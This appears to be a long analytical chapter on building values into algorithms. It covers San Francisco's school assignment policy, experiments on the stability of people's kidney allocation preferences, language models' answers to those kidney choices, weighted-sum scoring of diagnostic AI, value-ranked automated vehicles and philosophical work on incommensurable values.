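### A value and its formal stand-in

An algorithm can pursue values such as equity or community only through proxies it can compute, and it can score well on a proxy while serving the value badly. CTIP1 is a proxy for being underserved. Because it depends on a child's address, it reached only 53% of Black applicants in 2017, and it would also include a wealthy family that moved into an eligible area. Getting a first choice is a proxy for having a good opportunity, but it does not distinguish a family that chose freely from one that chose the only school it could reach.

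An auditor who checked only whether the software followed the rule would have found nothing wrong. Van de Poel's values hierarchy would not have exposed the problem by itself, since each part of the procedure was there to serve a value. Whether it did so depended on facts about families and schools. An auditable record therefore needs to include these factual assumptions and a separate measure of each value that can show when the assumptions fail. For diversity, the district could compare each school's make-up with the city's, regardless of how many families got their first choice.

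### From citywide choice to neighbourhood schools

In December 2020 the Board approved a plan to divide the city into zones. According to SFUSD's *SF Board of Education Approves New Student Assignment Policy for Elementary Students* (2020), families would choose among the schools in their zone, and the policy would take account of the demographics of each child's immediate surroundings.

Researchers who had worked with the district since 2019 used optimisation to design such zones and simulated how families would choose. *School choice in San Francisco* (Roth, 2026) quotes their findings. Zones combined with reserves (places set aside for particular groups) kept children close to home and reduced the concentration of minority students in high-poverty schools, but gave families less choice. Citywide choice with reserves and distance-based priority could reduce segregation further, but made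 assignments less predictable. No policy was best on every value. The results suggest that a matching algorithm can promote diversity if its designers build diversity into the rule, but these results depend on a model of how families chose in the past.

After several years of drawing maps, district staff concluded that the district's goals compete and that assignment rules alone can do little for diversity, according to SFUSD's *Study Session 1 Recap* (2026). Even large zones could not guarantee every child a place close to home unless the district also moved some programmes. The district never put the zones in place.

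On 13 October 2026 the Board voted 5 to 2 for a different plan, which would guarantee every child a place at a school near home. Families could still apply to citywide options such as language programmes and schools that run from kindergarten to eighth grade. The Board rejected an alternative that would also have let them apply to other schools with places left. *SF School Board Approves New Neighborhood Enrollment Plan Limiting School Choice* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that 72% of nearly 3,000 survey respondents said the alternative would meet their needs, compared with 48% for the plan the Board chose. Board members who supported the plan argued that choice favours families with time and resources and does not solve the problems of the schools those families avoid. Parents feared that less choice would hurt lower-income families and the southeast of the city.

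The vote only set a direction. According to SFUSD (2026), the Board will take its final vote on the policy on 13 April 2027, and the new system will start with children who enrol in 2028–29. The 2011 system stays in use until then.

The plan puts predictability and closeness to home ahead of choice, but its effect on diversity is unclear. San Francisco's neighbourhoods are segregated, though many schools have been more segregated still. The plan also depends on better local schools, which the district has promised to invest in. In 2013–14, 54% of kindergarten applicants did not list their local school.

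### People who like none of the options

In the survey, families could say that a plan would not meet their needs, but a ranked list of schools does not let them do so. Robertson and Salehi (2020) argue in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* that collecting preferences this way can hold back more just outcomes. A ranking shows which school a family likes best, but not whether it likes any of them. Parents who want a good school within walking distance may have none and so rank a distant one first, and the district records a success if their child gets in. The African American Parent Advisory Council had asked for high-quality programmes in poorly resourced neighbourhoods, with protected access for local students, but families could not express that request by ranking existing schools. Wealthier families can leave for private schools, while others have to take what is on the list.

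Rankings can also make the options harder to change. Many parents who had struggled to form a list later defended it as the best reflection of their child's interests, and advantaged families resisted efforts to widen access to popular schools. Schools that few people rank lose students, and the district has found it politically difficult to direct money to them. One year's preferences can therefore worsen the options for the next year's families.

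Robertson and Salehi still want to use preferences. They think collecting them can build trust where people have fairly equal power, and they cite the Pittsburgh project in support. For schools, they suggest asking families to weight factors such as distance and language programmes, letting them comment on the order of priorities, and holding public deliberation. Asking about factors instead of schools only partly answers their own objection, because someone still has to choose the factors, as the researchers did in Pittsburgh.

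The best reply is that open deliberation is much harder to compare and audit. In spring 2020 the district and its partners held 12 community workshops and met 11 community groups and city agencies. SFUSD's *Community Engagement* reports that, other things being equal, most families preferred a school close to home. Many also wanted to be able to choose, and many African American and Latinx families distrusted the redesign and worried that assignment by proximity would harm those with the least. A supporter of the 2026 plan can quote the first finding, and an opponent can quote the other two. The summary does not show how many people held each view or how much distance they would accept in return for more choice, so outsiders cannot check whether a policy follows from it.

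Rankings create records that critics can use as evidence. Robertson and colleagues could show where the priority for underserved children fell short because a journalist had obtained the application data through a public records request. Workshops also take time, so they can exclude the same families that the ranking system disadvantages, even when the district provides childcare and interpreters.

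### Combining discussion with a record

The district could answer both objections by using deliberation to draw up the options and structured questions to compare them. Families would first propose options, including ones that no assignment rule can provide, such as a new language programme in the southeast. The district would publish each proposal with its reasons for keeping or dropping it. Researchers would then simulate the remaining options and report a separate measure for each value, such as distance travelled, the chance of getting a particular school, and the number of low-income children in high-poverty schools.

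San Francisco has already used simulations in this way. In 2014 Matt Kasman, then a doctoral candidate at Stanford, showed district decision-makers that changing the order of priorities would hinder equitable access. Robertson and Salehi report that this helped persuade them to reject a proposal to put local children ahead of children from underserved neighbourhoods.

Families would next say whether each option was acceptable, rank the acceptable ones and explain any rejection, which would let them reject the whole list. The 2026 survey did part of this, but its reported percentages don't show how many respondents rejected both plans, which could be anywhere from none to 28%. The district should publish the share of families who reject every option, broken down by neighbourhood and income, together with their reasons. These comments matter as much as the counts, as they did in the lung exercise.

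People's answers may change during the process. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* describes a resource-allocation project (2023) in which people first wanted resources near their own homes but started to consider poverty and income once they were comparing cases. The district should therefore record answers before and after discussion so that outsiders can see what changed.

The Board could still reject the majority's preferred plan, and might have good reason to if that plan harmed the families with the fewest alternatives. But it would have to state which value it had put first and what it expected families to lose. Families also need to see draft maps and simulated results well before the vote in April 2027, because many participants in the 2020 workshops found it difficult to comment without knowing where the boundaries would be.

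## Kidney allocation experiments: how far stated moral preferences can be trusted

If San Francisco recorded families' answers before and after a discussion, it would learn who had changed their minds, but not which answer to build into the system. Researchers have studied this problem by asking participants which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Most participants were members of the public with nothing at stake. But some researchers asked the same person the same question up to 20 times, whereas the public exercise on lung allocation asked each question once.

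### The logit model

Like the Pittsburgh project, most of these studies model a person's choices as a weighted score plus random error. If x_A and x_B list the two patients' features, and b lists the person's weights, the probability of choosing A is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b · (x_A − x_B))).

This is the logit model, also called the Bradley–Terry model when people compare options in pairs. Its errors follow a slightly different distribution from those in the Pittsburgh model. A survey that infers people's weights from their choices is called a discrete choice experiment.

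Suppose someone's weights are 0.1 for each year of life gained and 0.5 for each dependant. Patient A would gain 10 years and has two dependants, so A scores 1.0 + 1.0 = 2.0. Patient B would gain 25 years and has no dependants, so B scores 2.5. The probability of choosing A is 1/(1 + exp(0.5)), or 38%. The ratio of the two weights, 0.5/0.1, gives an exchange rate of five years of life per dependant. If B gained only 20 years, the two patients would tie.

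Doubling both weights leaves the exchange rate at five years but lowers A's chance to 27%. The ratio of the weights therefore describes the trade-off, while their size describes how consistently the person applies it. Random mistakes shrink both weights but leave their ratio roughly unchanged, as long as the mistakes are unrelated to the patients' features. A careless participant can therefore have the same exchange rate as a careful one, and researchers only need more answers from the careless participant to estimate it.

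All this assumes that a second dependant counts as much as the first, that the weight of one feature doesn't depend on the others, and that the weights don't change from week to week. It also assumes that a person who chooses A over B has a reason for that choice. The kidney experiments cast doubt on each assumption, at least for some people.

Researchers also use discrete choice experiments to study general principles. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (Carroll, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used one to measure how much 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia valued 11 ethical principles in AI systems for medicine, finance and education. On average, participants valued privacy, fairness and transparency most. But the analysis sorted participants into four groups by their patterns of choice, and these averages poorly describe the largest group, the 47% who showed no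 specific preference for any principle except responsibility. The experiment also treated participants as consumers, so it may have measured what they want from a product rather than what they think is right.

### How often people change their answers

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked participants to make 60 choices per session in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared in every session, laid out differently each time to make them harder to recognise. The researchers recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another, and analysed only those who answered at least half the questions (19 and 52 people).

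In the second study, three of the repeated pairs were easy, and participants gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time. The other three were hard. In one of them, patient A would gain 10 years of life, had one elderly dependant and had waited five years. Patient B would gain 20 years, had no dependants and had waited three years. The patients also differed in weight and in how many hours they could work. The group chose A 52.9% of the time, but individuals gave their own usual answer 86.4% of the time, and the figures for the other two hard pairs were similar. Only five of the 52 participants never changed an answer to any repeated pair. The paper's abstract gives the rate of changed answers to controversial pairs as 10–18%, but its tables show 10–14%.

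A rate of 86% is less reassuring than it sounds. Someone who tossed a coin 20 times would get the more common side about 59% of the time on average. If a person gives their usual answer 86% of the time, two of their answers picked at random will differ about a quarter of the time, so a survey that asks only once may record an answer the person would not repeat.

The logit model predicts changed answers when two patients have similar scores, which is where they occurred, so the changes do not in themselves contradict the model. For the hard pairs, answers were more stable the further apart a participant's weights put the two patients (a correlation of 0.43). Carelessness doesn't explain the changes well, because on the pair above people took 13.7 seconds on average when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they kept to it. They could also take back a choice with a button,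 but did so less than 2% of the time.

Changes in the weights themselves would be more damaging to the model. To test for them, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Models of the same person from different sessions made the same prediction about 80% of the time, compared with about 74% for models of different people. People therefore seemed to agree with themselves only slightly more than with others.

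This comparison probably exaggerates the problem. To compare different people, the researchers used models fitted to all of each person's sessions, but to compare a person with themselves, they used models fitted to single sessions, which leaves more room for error. Even for simulated participants who followed a fixed rule perfectly, the session models matched only 88% of the time. The remaining gap of seven to nine points is real, but it could come from mistakes as easily as from changing weights, because the simulated participants never made mistakes.

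*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up, provides better evidence on this. It analysed 404 people who completed three to five sessions, each with 60 pairs of patients described by eight features. Depending on the pair, participants departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time on average. Models fitted to a person's answers in different sessions also matched less closely as the time between the sessions grew. Independent mistakes would not produce this decline, because they would make two sessions differ by the same amount however far apart they were.

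Some of these participants relied on fewer features as the study went on, while others changed unpredictably. People who took more features into account gave less stable answers, so someone with a more complicated view of the problem can look unreliable. AI models trained on the answers of participants whose answers and weights were both unstable had error rates 5–16% higher than models trained on those of stable participants. About two thirds of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks dropped out before completing three sessions, and the study may have missed some of the instability if those who stayed were more consistent than those who left.

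### How people explain their choices

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the US public and asked them to talk through three choices between patients. Two of the pairs of patients came from the earlier stability study, and the interviewees also split on them, 14 to 6 and 12 to 8.

Half the interviewees used thresholds or other rules that a simple weight cannot represent. Some cared whether a patient had any dependants but not how many. One of them reasoned that losing a parent is an enormous loss whether one child suffers it or two. Others ignored waiting time until it reached about five years, because the interviewer had told them that people on dialysis live five to ten years on average. Two thought dependants mattered only if the dependants or the patient were young.

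Thresholds like these distort exchange rates. Suppose someone thinks the first dependant is worth ten years of life and any others are worth nothing. A logit model fitted to patients with zero, one or two dependants will put the rate at about five years per dependant, which is five years too low for the first and five years too high for the second. Asking more questions makes the estimate more precise but does not correct this error.

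When the choice was hard, some interviewees went by the single feature they cared about most, and others counted points for each patient. Many said weighing the features was closest to what they did, but they could say only which features mattered more, not by how much.

People also weighted the same feature for different reasons. Some counted heavy drinking against a patient because it might damage the new kidney, and others did so because they held the patient responsible for the illness. A logit model gives alcohol a negative weight for both groups, but only the second group is making a moral judgement about the patient's past. The first group is predicting how long the transplant will last, and should drop the weight if doctors find a better way to predict that.

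Four of the 20 participants changed an opinion while explaining it. One had said that the hours a patient could work shouldn't matter, then used them as a sign of how good the patient's life would be after the transplant. Six expressed uncertainty about their judgements. The interviews also have weaknesses. Participants sometimes confused how they had chosen with how they thought a hospital should choose, and people may make their reasoning sound tidier than it was.

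Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, designed a model that can represent such rules. The model first transforms each feature according to a rule learned from the person's answers, for example by reducing the number of dependants to "none" or "some", or by ignoring working hours. It then combines the transformed features with a fixed formula such as the logit. A rule for one feature can also depend on the value of another. On kidney choices, these models predicted people's answers at least as accurately as earlier ones. They are also easier to check with the person, who can accept or reject a rule such as "having any dependants is worth ten years".

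### Choosing the next question from earlier answers

Learning thresholds and interactions takes more answers than learning one weight per feature, and participants get tired. Active learning reduces the number of questions by using earlier answers to choose the next one. Suppose all we know is that someone values a dependant at between 0 and 16 years of life. The first question is whether one dependant outweighs eight years. The next is about four years or twelve, depending on the answer, and each later question also halves the remaining range. Four consistent answers narrow the range to one year. A random question, such as whether a dependant outweighs 15 years, will usually narrow it much less.

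But if the true figure is five years and the person makes a mistake on the first question, every later question is about the range from 8 to 16. Practical methods are less fragile because they can allow for mistakes. They still concentrate on close calls, which are the most informative about a person's weights, but people's answers to these questions are also the least stable.

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, tested how much this matters. They simulated 50 participants for each condition, who answered up to 50 questions about cases with 3 to 15 features. They compared random questions with two active learning methods. One asks about the pair for which its current model can predict the choice with the least certainty. The other, a Bayesian method, asks the question whose answer is expected to be most informative.

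| Behaviour of the simulated participants | Active learning compared with random questions |
| --- | --- |
| Kept the same weights throughout | Better |
| Changed their weights partway, with 5 features | Bayesian method often ahead again within 10 to 20 questions |
| Changed their weights after 20 or 30 questions, with 10 features | Often no better, sometimes worse |
| Followed if-then rules, not weights | No better or worse with few features; Bayesian method slightly better with many |
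| Had fixed weights but made random errors in their answers | Bayesian method better, even with large errors |
| Used slightly different weights for each question | Little or no advantage, except when the differences were small |

The last two rows matter most for the kidney studies. A person who applies fixed weights carelessly looks much like a person whose weights keep shifting, since both give inconsistent answers when a question is repeated. Active learning still helps if the person is merely careless, but it does little if their weights shift. The simulations cannot show how common each kind of person is in reality, so a designer would need to repeat some questions before relying on the method.

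### Letting people decline to choose

In all the experiments so far, participants had to pick a patient. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) let some participants flip a coin instead. In the first of two studies, 62 people had this option and 60 did not, and everyone answered the same 15 questions.

| | Chose the more popular patient | Chose the less popular patient | Flipped a coin |
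| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coin allowed | 581 | 74 | 275 |
| Forced to choose | 751 | 149 | – |

People who could flip a coin did so 30% of the time. If they had been indifferent, forcing them to choose would have split those answers evenly, and the less popular patients would have received about 23% of all choices. The group that had to choose picked them 17% of the time. Assuming the two groups were otherwise alike, people who would have flipped a coin choose the more popular patient about 70% of the time when they have to choose, so they have a leaning but would rather not act on it.

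Forcing people to choose can exaggerate the weight they seem to give a small difference. In one comparison, two patients were identical except that one had three alcoholic drinks a week and the other had four. Participants overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the lighter drinker when they had to choose, but most flipped a coin when they had that option. A researcher who saw only the forced answers would conclude that participants thought one drink a week should decide who gets a kidney, which most of them apparently didn't believe.

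The second study had 132 people in each group, who answered 40 questions each. McElfresh and colleagues fitted several models of indecision to each person's answers. Of the 106 people who flipped a coin at least once, the best model for 29 was one in which people flip when the two patients' scores are close. For another 22, it was one in which people flip when both patients seem very deserving. The standard logit was best for only five, and a neural network, which doesn't explain the indecision, was best for 30.

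A model in which people refuse to choose unless one patient is better on every feature was not the best fit for anyone in this group. This is some evidence against the idea that people find such considerations impossible to compare, but the choices involved only three features (age, drinking and dependants). The differences between models were also modest, and the researchers fitted them to only 20 answers per person. In the forced group, the best explanatory models gave a typical new answer a probability of about 62%, compared with 58% for the logit.

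### Language models facing the same choices

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) presented choices from these and similar experiments to nine language models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

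The researchers compared the language models' priorities with earlier answers from 289 people who had judged every pairing of eight patients. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day, and was either healthy or had skin cancer in remission. The researchers ran each model 30 times on the same 28 pairs. All the models put the same two patients at the top as people did, and the same two at the bottom. In ranking the middle four, people gave age more weight than drinking, while many of the models did the reverse. Only two of the Gemini models matched the human order completely.

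Several models applied something close to a strict ranking of patient attributes. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker, whatever else was true of the two patients. People usually preferred the younger patient too, but could switch to the older one if the younger patient drank heavily and had had cancer.

These priorities also depended on how the researchers asked the questions. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku put drinking ahead of age when the conversation included their earlier answers, but reversed that order when each question stood alone. Anyone using either model in place of human stakeholders would have to decide which set of priorities to treat as the model's own.

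The models' answers varied much less than people's. In a separate set of 14 choices, 17% of human answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6.2% for eight of the models. Less variety is unsurprising when all 60 answers come from one model rather than a population, but it would still matter in a hospital, where a single model could settle every close case the same way. The models also departed from the human majority on several of the hard pairs from the stability study. This counts less against them because the majority on one of those pairs was 53% and people often contradicted themselves.

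When the researchers added the option to flip a coin, the models rarely took it. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it most often, but still far less often than people did. Rewording the option, for example as "I need more information", made little difference for most models.

Further training improved the models' predictions of people's choices more than their predictions of people's indecision. Dickerson and colleagues trained four smaller open models on 3,960 human decisions. The best, Qwen-3-14B, went from predicting 58% of people's forced choices to 77%, about the same as a simple decision tree trained on the same data. The trained models also began to flip coins, but more than 60% of their flips were in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped.

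### Noise, or no settled exchange rate

People's changing answers could be measurement noise, with mistakes and distractions obscuring each person's stable exchange rate. Answers stay stable on easy pairs and change mostly where scores are close, which supports this explanation. Alternatively, many people may have no settled exchange rate, and make one up or revise it as they answer. The interviews support this, as does the finding that a person's weights drift further apart over time.

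The drift is the hardest evidence for the noise view to explain, but the surveys may have caused some of it. Someone facing a fourth session of 60 kidney patients might start looking at only one or two features out of boredom. The evidence best fits a mixture of noise and changing preferences. Most people seem to have a rough sense of how much one feature should count against another, which is good enough when one patient has a much stronger case, and for some people those weights change over time.

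If the problem is noise, a designer should collect more answers. A person who gives their true answer 86% of the time has a 14% chance of being wrong when asked once. Taking the majority of three answers to the same question cuts that to about 5%, and the majority of five to about 2%, if the mistakes are independent. Combining many people's answers also helps, because random mistakes partly cancel out.

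If a person has no settled rate for trading dependants against years of life, collecting more answers produces a precise estimate of something that doesn't exist. Suppose someone treats a dependant as worth three years of life in one session and eight in another. A model fitted to both sessions might estimate five or six, with a margin of error that shrinks as the answers accumulate, though the person never used that rate. The designer should report the range instead. If one patient has an extra dependant and the other would gain ten more years, the second patient comes first at either rate. If the second patient would gain only five more years, the two rates favour different patients, and the survey can't be used to choose between them.

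A designer can find out whether noise or change over time is the more serious problem by repeating some questions within a session and again some weeks later. Noise alone should make people equally inconsistent over both intervals. Keswani and colleagues distinguish changes that come from reflection, which a system should follow, from those that come from fatigue, which it should ignore. A record of choices doesn't separate the two, so the designer should ask people why their answers changed. If someone has thought of a new consideration, the later answer should replace the earlier one rather than be averaged with it.

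An outsider can then rerun the system's past decisions at both ends of the range of exchange rates and count how many change. If only 2% change, a rough rate was enough, but if 40% do, the designers chose the policy themselves, even if they took the rate from a survey. For the cases that change, a hospital needs another rule, such as a lottery or priority for whoever has waited longest, and someone with the authority to adopt it.

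## Medical diagnosis and automated driving: a common scale or a partial ranking

A designer who knows only roughly how much of one value people would trade for another can still pick a number within that range and put every value on one scale. Or the designer can leave some values unranked and specify who decides when they conflict. A 2026 framework for comparing AI systems that diagnose patients uses a common scale, while a 2025 proposal for automated vehicles leaves some values unranked. Neither paper reports a trial, so they mainly show what each approach commits a designer to.

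### Scoring two diagnostic systems

Multi-criteria decision analysis is a family of methods for comparing options on several criteria at once. The analytic hierarchy process is one of them. *Operationalizing Pluralist AI Governance with the Integrated Axiology–MCDA Framework* (Sun, Isovic and Dodig-Crnkovic, 2026) uses a simpler one, the weighted sum, because stakeholders can follow it easily. Like the lung score, it multiplies each rating by a weight and adds up the results. The weights add up to 1.

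Before scoring anything, the people involved sort the values into three kinds. Intrinsic values, such as dignity, justice, autonomy and privacy, matter for their own sake. Instrumental values, such as accuracy and efficiency, matter for what they help to achieve. Relational values, such as trust and accountability, arise between people, institutions and AI systems. The framework's forerunner, *Axiology and the Evolution of Ethics in the Age of AI* (2025), did not include relational values. Intrinsic values are supposed to act as limits. If an option falls below a minimum level on any of them, the committee should exclude or reconsider it before adding up the scores.

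The procedure has seven stages. The committee describes the decision and the stakeholders, chooses criteria, scores the options, agrees on weights, calculates the totals, tries other weights, and then makes a judgement and records its reasons.

Suppose option A scores 0.9 on accuracy and 0.4 on privacy, and option B scores 0.7 and 0.8. If accuracy has weight w, privacy has weight 1 − w, and the totals are

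S(A) = 0.9w + 0.4(1 − w) = 0.4 + 0.5w

S(B) = 0.7w + 0.8(1 − w) = 0.8 − 0.1w.

They are equal when 0.6w = 0.4, so the preferred option changes when accuracy's weight passes two thirds.

| Weight of accuracy | Score of A | Score of B | Preferred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.75 | B |
| 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.74 | B |
| 0.667 | 0.733 | 0.733 | tie |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.72 | A |

A leads by 0.2 on accuracy and B leads by 0.4 on privacy, so A ranks higher only for someone who values a point of accuracy at more than two points of privacy. Stakeholders can debate that comparison more easily than a weight of 0.667, provided they know what a point means on each scale. Knowing this was also the difficulty with the lung weights.

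Sensitivity analysis is used to find such switch points. Sun and colleagues illustrate it with a hypothetical hospital, using invented scores and weights. System A learns from extensive patient data, including genomes and family histories. System B collects less data, with consent, and uses privacy-protecting techniques. On a scale from 1 to 4, A scores 4 for accuracy, 2 for privacy and 2 for fairness, meaning equal performance across demographic groups. B scores 3, 4 and 4. B has the higher weighted score in four of five clinical settings. A wins in the emergency department, where accuracy has a weight of 0.70, by 3.4 to 3.3. The ranking again switches at an accuracy weight of about two thirds.

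Sun and colleagues give that figure assuming equal weights for privacy and fairness, but the split between the two doesn't matter because each system's privacy score equals its fairness score. Adding fairness to the list therefore has the same effect as giving privacy more weight. If all criteria count equally, accuracy has half the total weight on a list of two criteria and a third on a list of three, so whoever writes the list influences the result before anyone discusses weights.

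The scores also involve judgements. Sun and colleagues describe them as ordinal, so a 4 is better than a 3 but not by any particular amount. A weighted sum, however, treats all the steps as equal. If the hospital labelled its four grades 1, 2, 3 and 5, their order would be the same, but the switch point would fall from 67% to 60%. Sun and colleagues warn of false precision. They also warn that easily measured values, such as accuracy, may crowd out dignity and trust, and their hospital example omits relational values for simplicity.

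### A car that leaves some values unranked

Engineers define an "operational design domain" for an automated vehicle, which is the set of conditions, such as road type, weather and speed, in which it can drive safely. *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (Rakow, Collenette and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding values to it. A value-aligned operational design domain specifies which goals the vehicle may sacrifice for which others, under what conditions, and who takes over when those conditions end. The goals form a ranking with several levels, and goals on the same level count as incomparable.

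AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025), written by the same researchers for general readers, suggests that safety might always rank above comfort. Whether punctuality or saving energy ranks higher depends on the trip. Punctuality might come first on the way to an important meeting and saving energy on a leisure trip, and sometimes neither has priority.

In one of their scenarios, a car is driving on a motorway to a location Z and has three goals on the same level: lower emissions, a shorter journey and smooth traffic flow. It may start deciding between them only if it does not plan to leave the motorway within 60 seconds. It may continue as long as it is on the motorway in normal traffic, is still heading for Z and does not plan to exit within 30 seconds. The driver has agreed to let the journey take up to 20% longer.

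Suppose the trip normally takes 60 minutes, so the limit is 72. Driving more slowly to save energy would lengthen the trip to 66 minutes. The car may slow down without asking, or it may equally well keep its speed. If it predicts with 85% confidence that the trip will exceed 72 minutes, it asks the driver what to do. If it predicts with 70% confidence that it must leave the motorway within 30 seconds, it hands over control. Because the driver may not respond, the car also calculates the last moment an answer would help and prepares a fallback manoeuvre.

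These confidence levels are value judgements as well, because someone had to decide how readily the car should interrupt people. Asking only at 85% confidence implies, by the threshold formula for false alarms and missed cases, that a needless question is nearly six times as bad as failing to ask when the trip will run over. That ratio probably overstates the designers' dislike of interrupting, since the car can wait a minute and ask when its confidence is higher.

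As long as the car stays within its limits, the design gives it little guidance on choosing among the three goals. Rakow and colleagues leave that choice to "situational judgement", and suggest that preferences or rules of thumb, perhaps learned from users' feedback, could refine the order later. The car would then acquire a ranking that no stakeholder had discussed. Rakow and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled how often a vehicle may set a value aside before it counts as misaligned. As an approximation, they suggest rules for a whole journey, such as putting the environment ahead of efficient driving for more than half the distance. An auditor could check compliance in the car's logs, but a car could comply by saving energy only where doing so adds no time to the journey.

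Rakow and colleagues also describe how to identify which values belong in the ranking. Developers begin with rough assumptions about what people care about, use simulation to find situations in which goals clash, and discuss those situations with the people concerned. For example, cyclists may feel intimidated by cars that pass them legally but closely. Showing them the scene with different lighting and road surfaces might reveal that splashing water and noise matter to them as well as distance. Complaints after the car's release can also reveal such concerns, but only if the car has logged more than its distance and speed.

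A car can hand the decision to its driver when the driver has minutes to think. In another example from AIhub, a dog runs into the road, and the car has a fraction of a second to choose between the oncoming lane, the roadside barrier and the dog. No passenger can decide that quickly, so the designers must rank the options in advance. A hospital choosing a diagnostic system has months, and could leave accuracy and privacy unranked until it has heard from patients. In that respect, a partial ranking suits the hospital better than the car.

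### Whether values share a scale

Philosophers disagree about whether a weighted sum of moral values makes sense, and much of the confusion comes from the similar words "incommensurable" and "incomparable". In *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, Chang calls two things incommensurable if no common unit can measure the value of both. They are incomparable if there is no positive fact about how they compare, such as that one is better or that they are equally good. Any comparison also has to be in some respect, so cheese can be better than chalk for taste but not simply better.

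Incommensurable things can still be comparable. Chang's example is justice and mercy, which plausibly have no common unit. A state policy of proportional punishment nevertheless does more for political legitimacy than a traffic warden's merciful decision not to write a parking ticket. The same may be true of accuracy and privacy. A diagnostic system that finds hundreds more cancers, and once reveals a patient's postcode, is better for patients than one that does neither, and we can conclude this without a common unit.

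A weighted sum requires more than such comparisons, because it has to specify how much of one value makes up for a given loss of another. Chang argues that if the values are incommensurable, methods that assume a common unit, such as cost-benefit analysis, are at best "crude heuristics for rational choice".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) discusses the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of someone choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but they don't seem equally good either. If they were, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, and it doesn't seem to be. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument.

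With a weight of two thirds for accuracy, diagnostic systems A and B tie at 0.733. If A's accuracy rises from 0.900 to 0.901, A scores higher. Someone who thinks that so small an improvement could not settle the choice did not consider the two systems equally good, even though their scores were the same.

Raz concludes that such options are incommensurable, by which he means roughly what Chang means by incomparable. In *Incommensurability and agency* (1999), he argues that reasons alone therefore cannot fully explain what people want. Chang thinks options can also be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. According to *Hard Choices* (2017), this is what makes typical hard choices hard. John Broome instead attributes the puzzle to vagueness. Just as it can be neither true nor false that a man with thinning hair is bald, it can be neither true nor false that one career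 is better than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that critics have found many counterexamples to a principle Broome's argument depends on. Others defend the vagueness view as the simplest explanation, since everyone already accepts that evaluative words can be vague.

The dispute matters to people who have to justify a decision. In Chang's *Introduction* to a collection of essays on the subject, the judge of a piano competition has to explain to the loser why the other pianist won. The prize is for musical talent, so the judge has to compare the two pianists on that and can't just say that the winner played the judge's favourite Chopin. Chang argues that no choice between two incomparable options can be justified in terms of what matters. Options that are on a par can still be compared.

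A designer doesn't have to settle this dispute, because a range of weights can represent the judgement that neither option is better. Suppose stakeholders consider any weight for accuracy between 0.5 and 0.8 reasonable. A wins at weights above 0.667 and B at weights below it, so neither ranks above the other. If A's accuracy improves to 0.91, the switch point moves only to 0.656, and there is still no winner. No single weight can reproduce this pattern, which Raz described. The committee can still reject a third system with an accuracy of 0.95 and a privacy score of 0.1 without agreeing on a weight, because it would beat A only at weights above 0.857.

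Raz also had a more radical reason for refusing to compare. According to Chang's *Against Constitutive Incommensurability*, Raz held that indignation at being offered money for a friendship is part of what friendship is, so someone who would consider the offer is incapable of being a friend. Chang opposes this view, as the title indicates. One can reply that people refuse such offers because friendship is obviously worth more than money, which is itself a comparison. But Raz's view helps explain why patients might object if a hospital put any price on their dignity, however high.

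### When a gain pays for a wrong

A weighted sum allows a large gain in one value to make up for a grave wrong in another. Suppose a hospital trains a system on the records of patients who refused consent, and the system therefore scores 1 for performance but 0 for consent. A second system scores 0.7 for performance and 1 for consent. If performance has a weight of 0.8 and consent a weight of 0.2, the first system wins by 0.80 to 0.76, even though the hospital overrode every refusal.

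Sun and colleagues require every intrinsic value to have a weight above zero, but the system that ignores refusals still wins whenever consent has a weight below about 23%. Their minimum levels would prevent this, but they don't set any in their hospital example, where a minimum of 3 for privacy would have ruled out System A even in the emergency department.

The problem also arises between people, when small benefits to many outweigh ruin for a few. *AI in Public Decision-Making* (de Fine Licht and Folland, 2025) discusses two Dutch cases. The government used SyRI, which linked data from several agencies to detect welfare fraud, until a court in The Hague ruled in 2020 that it violated the right to private life. In the childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, and some were financially ruined.

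Their framework for public administrators has five steps. Administrators measure harms and benefits, partly with questionnaires about well-being, and weigh them against each other. They check the system against criteria such as accuracy, fairness and legality. They then eliminate clearly inferior options and settle any remaining conflict through public deliberation. The framework sets minimum levels, prioritizes preventing serious harm, and gives harms extra weight.

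### Minimum levels, strict priority and extra weight for harm

Under de Fine Licht and Folland's minimum levels, an agency may not deploy a system that fails any criterion. The system must comply fully on legality, fairness (with limits on disparities set in advance) and people's ability to appeal. On the other criteria, partial compliance is enough if the agency has a plan with a deadline for full compliance. Yaacov (2025), in *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI*, similarly proposes a universal moral threshold and allows local weighing only among options that pass it.

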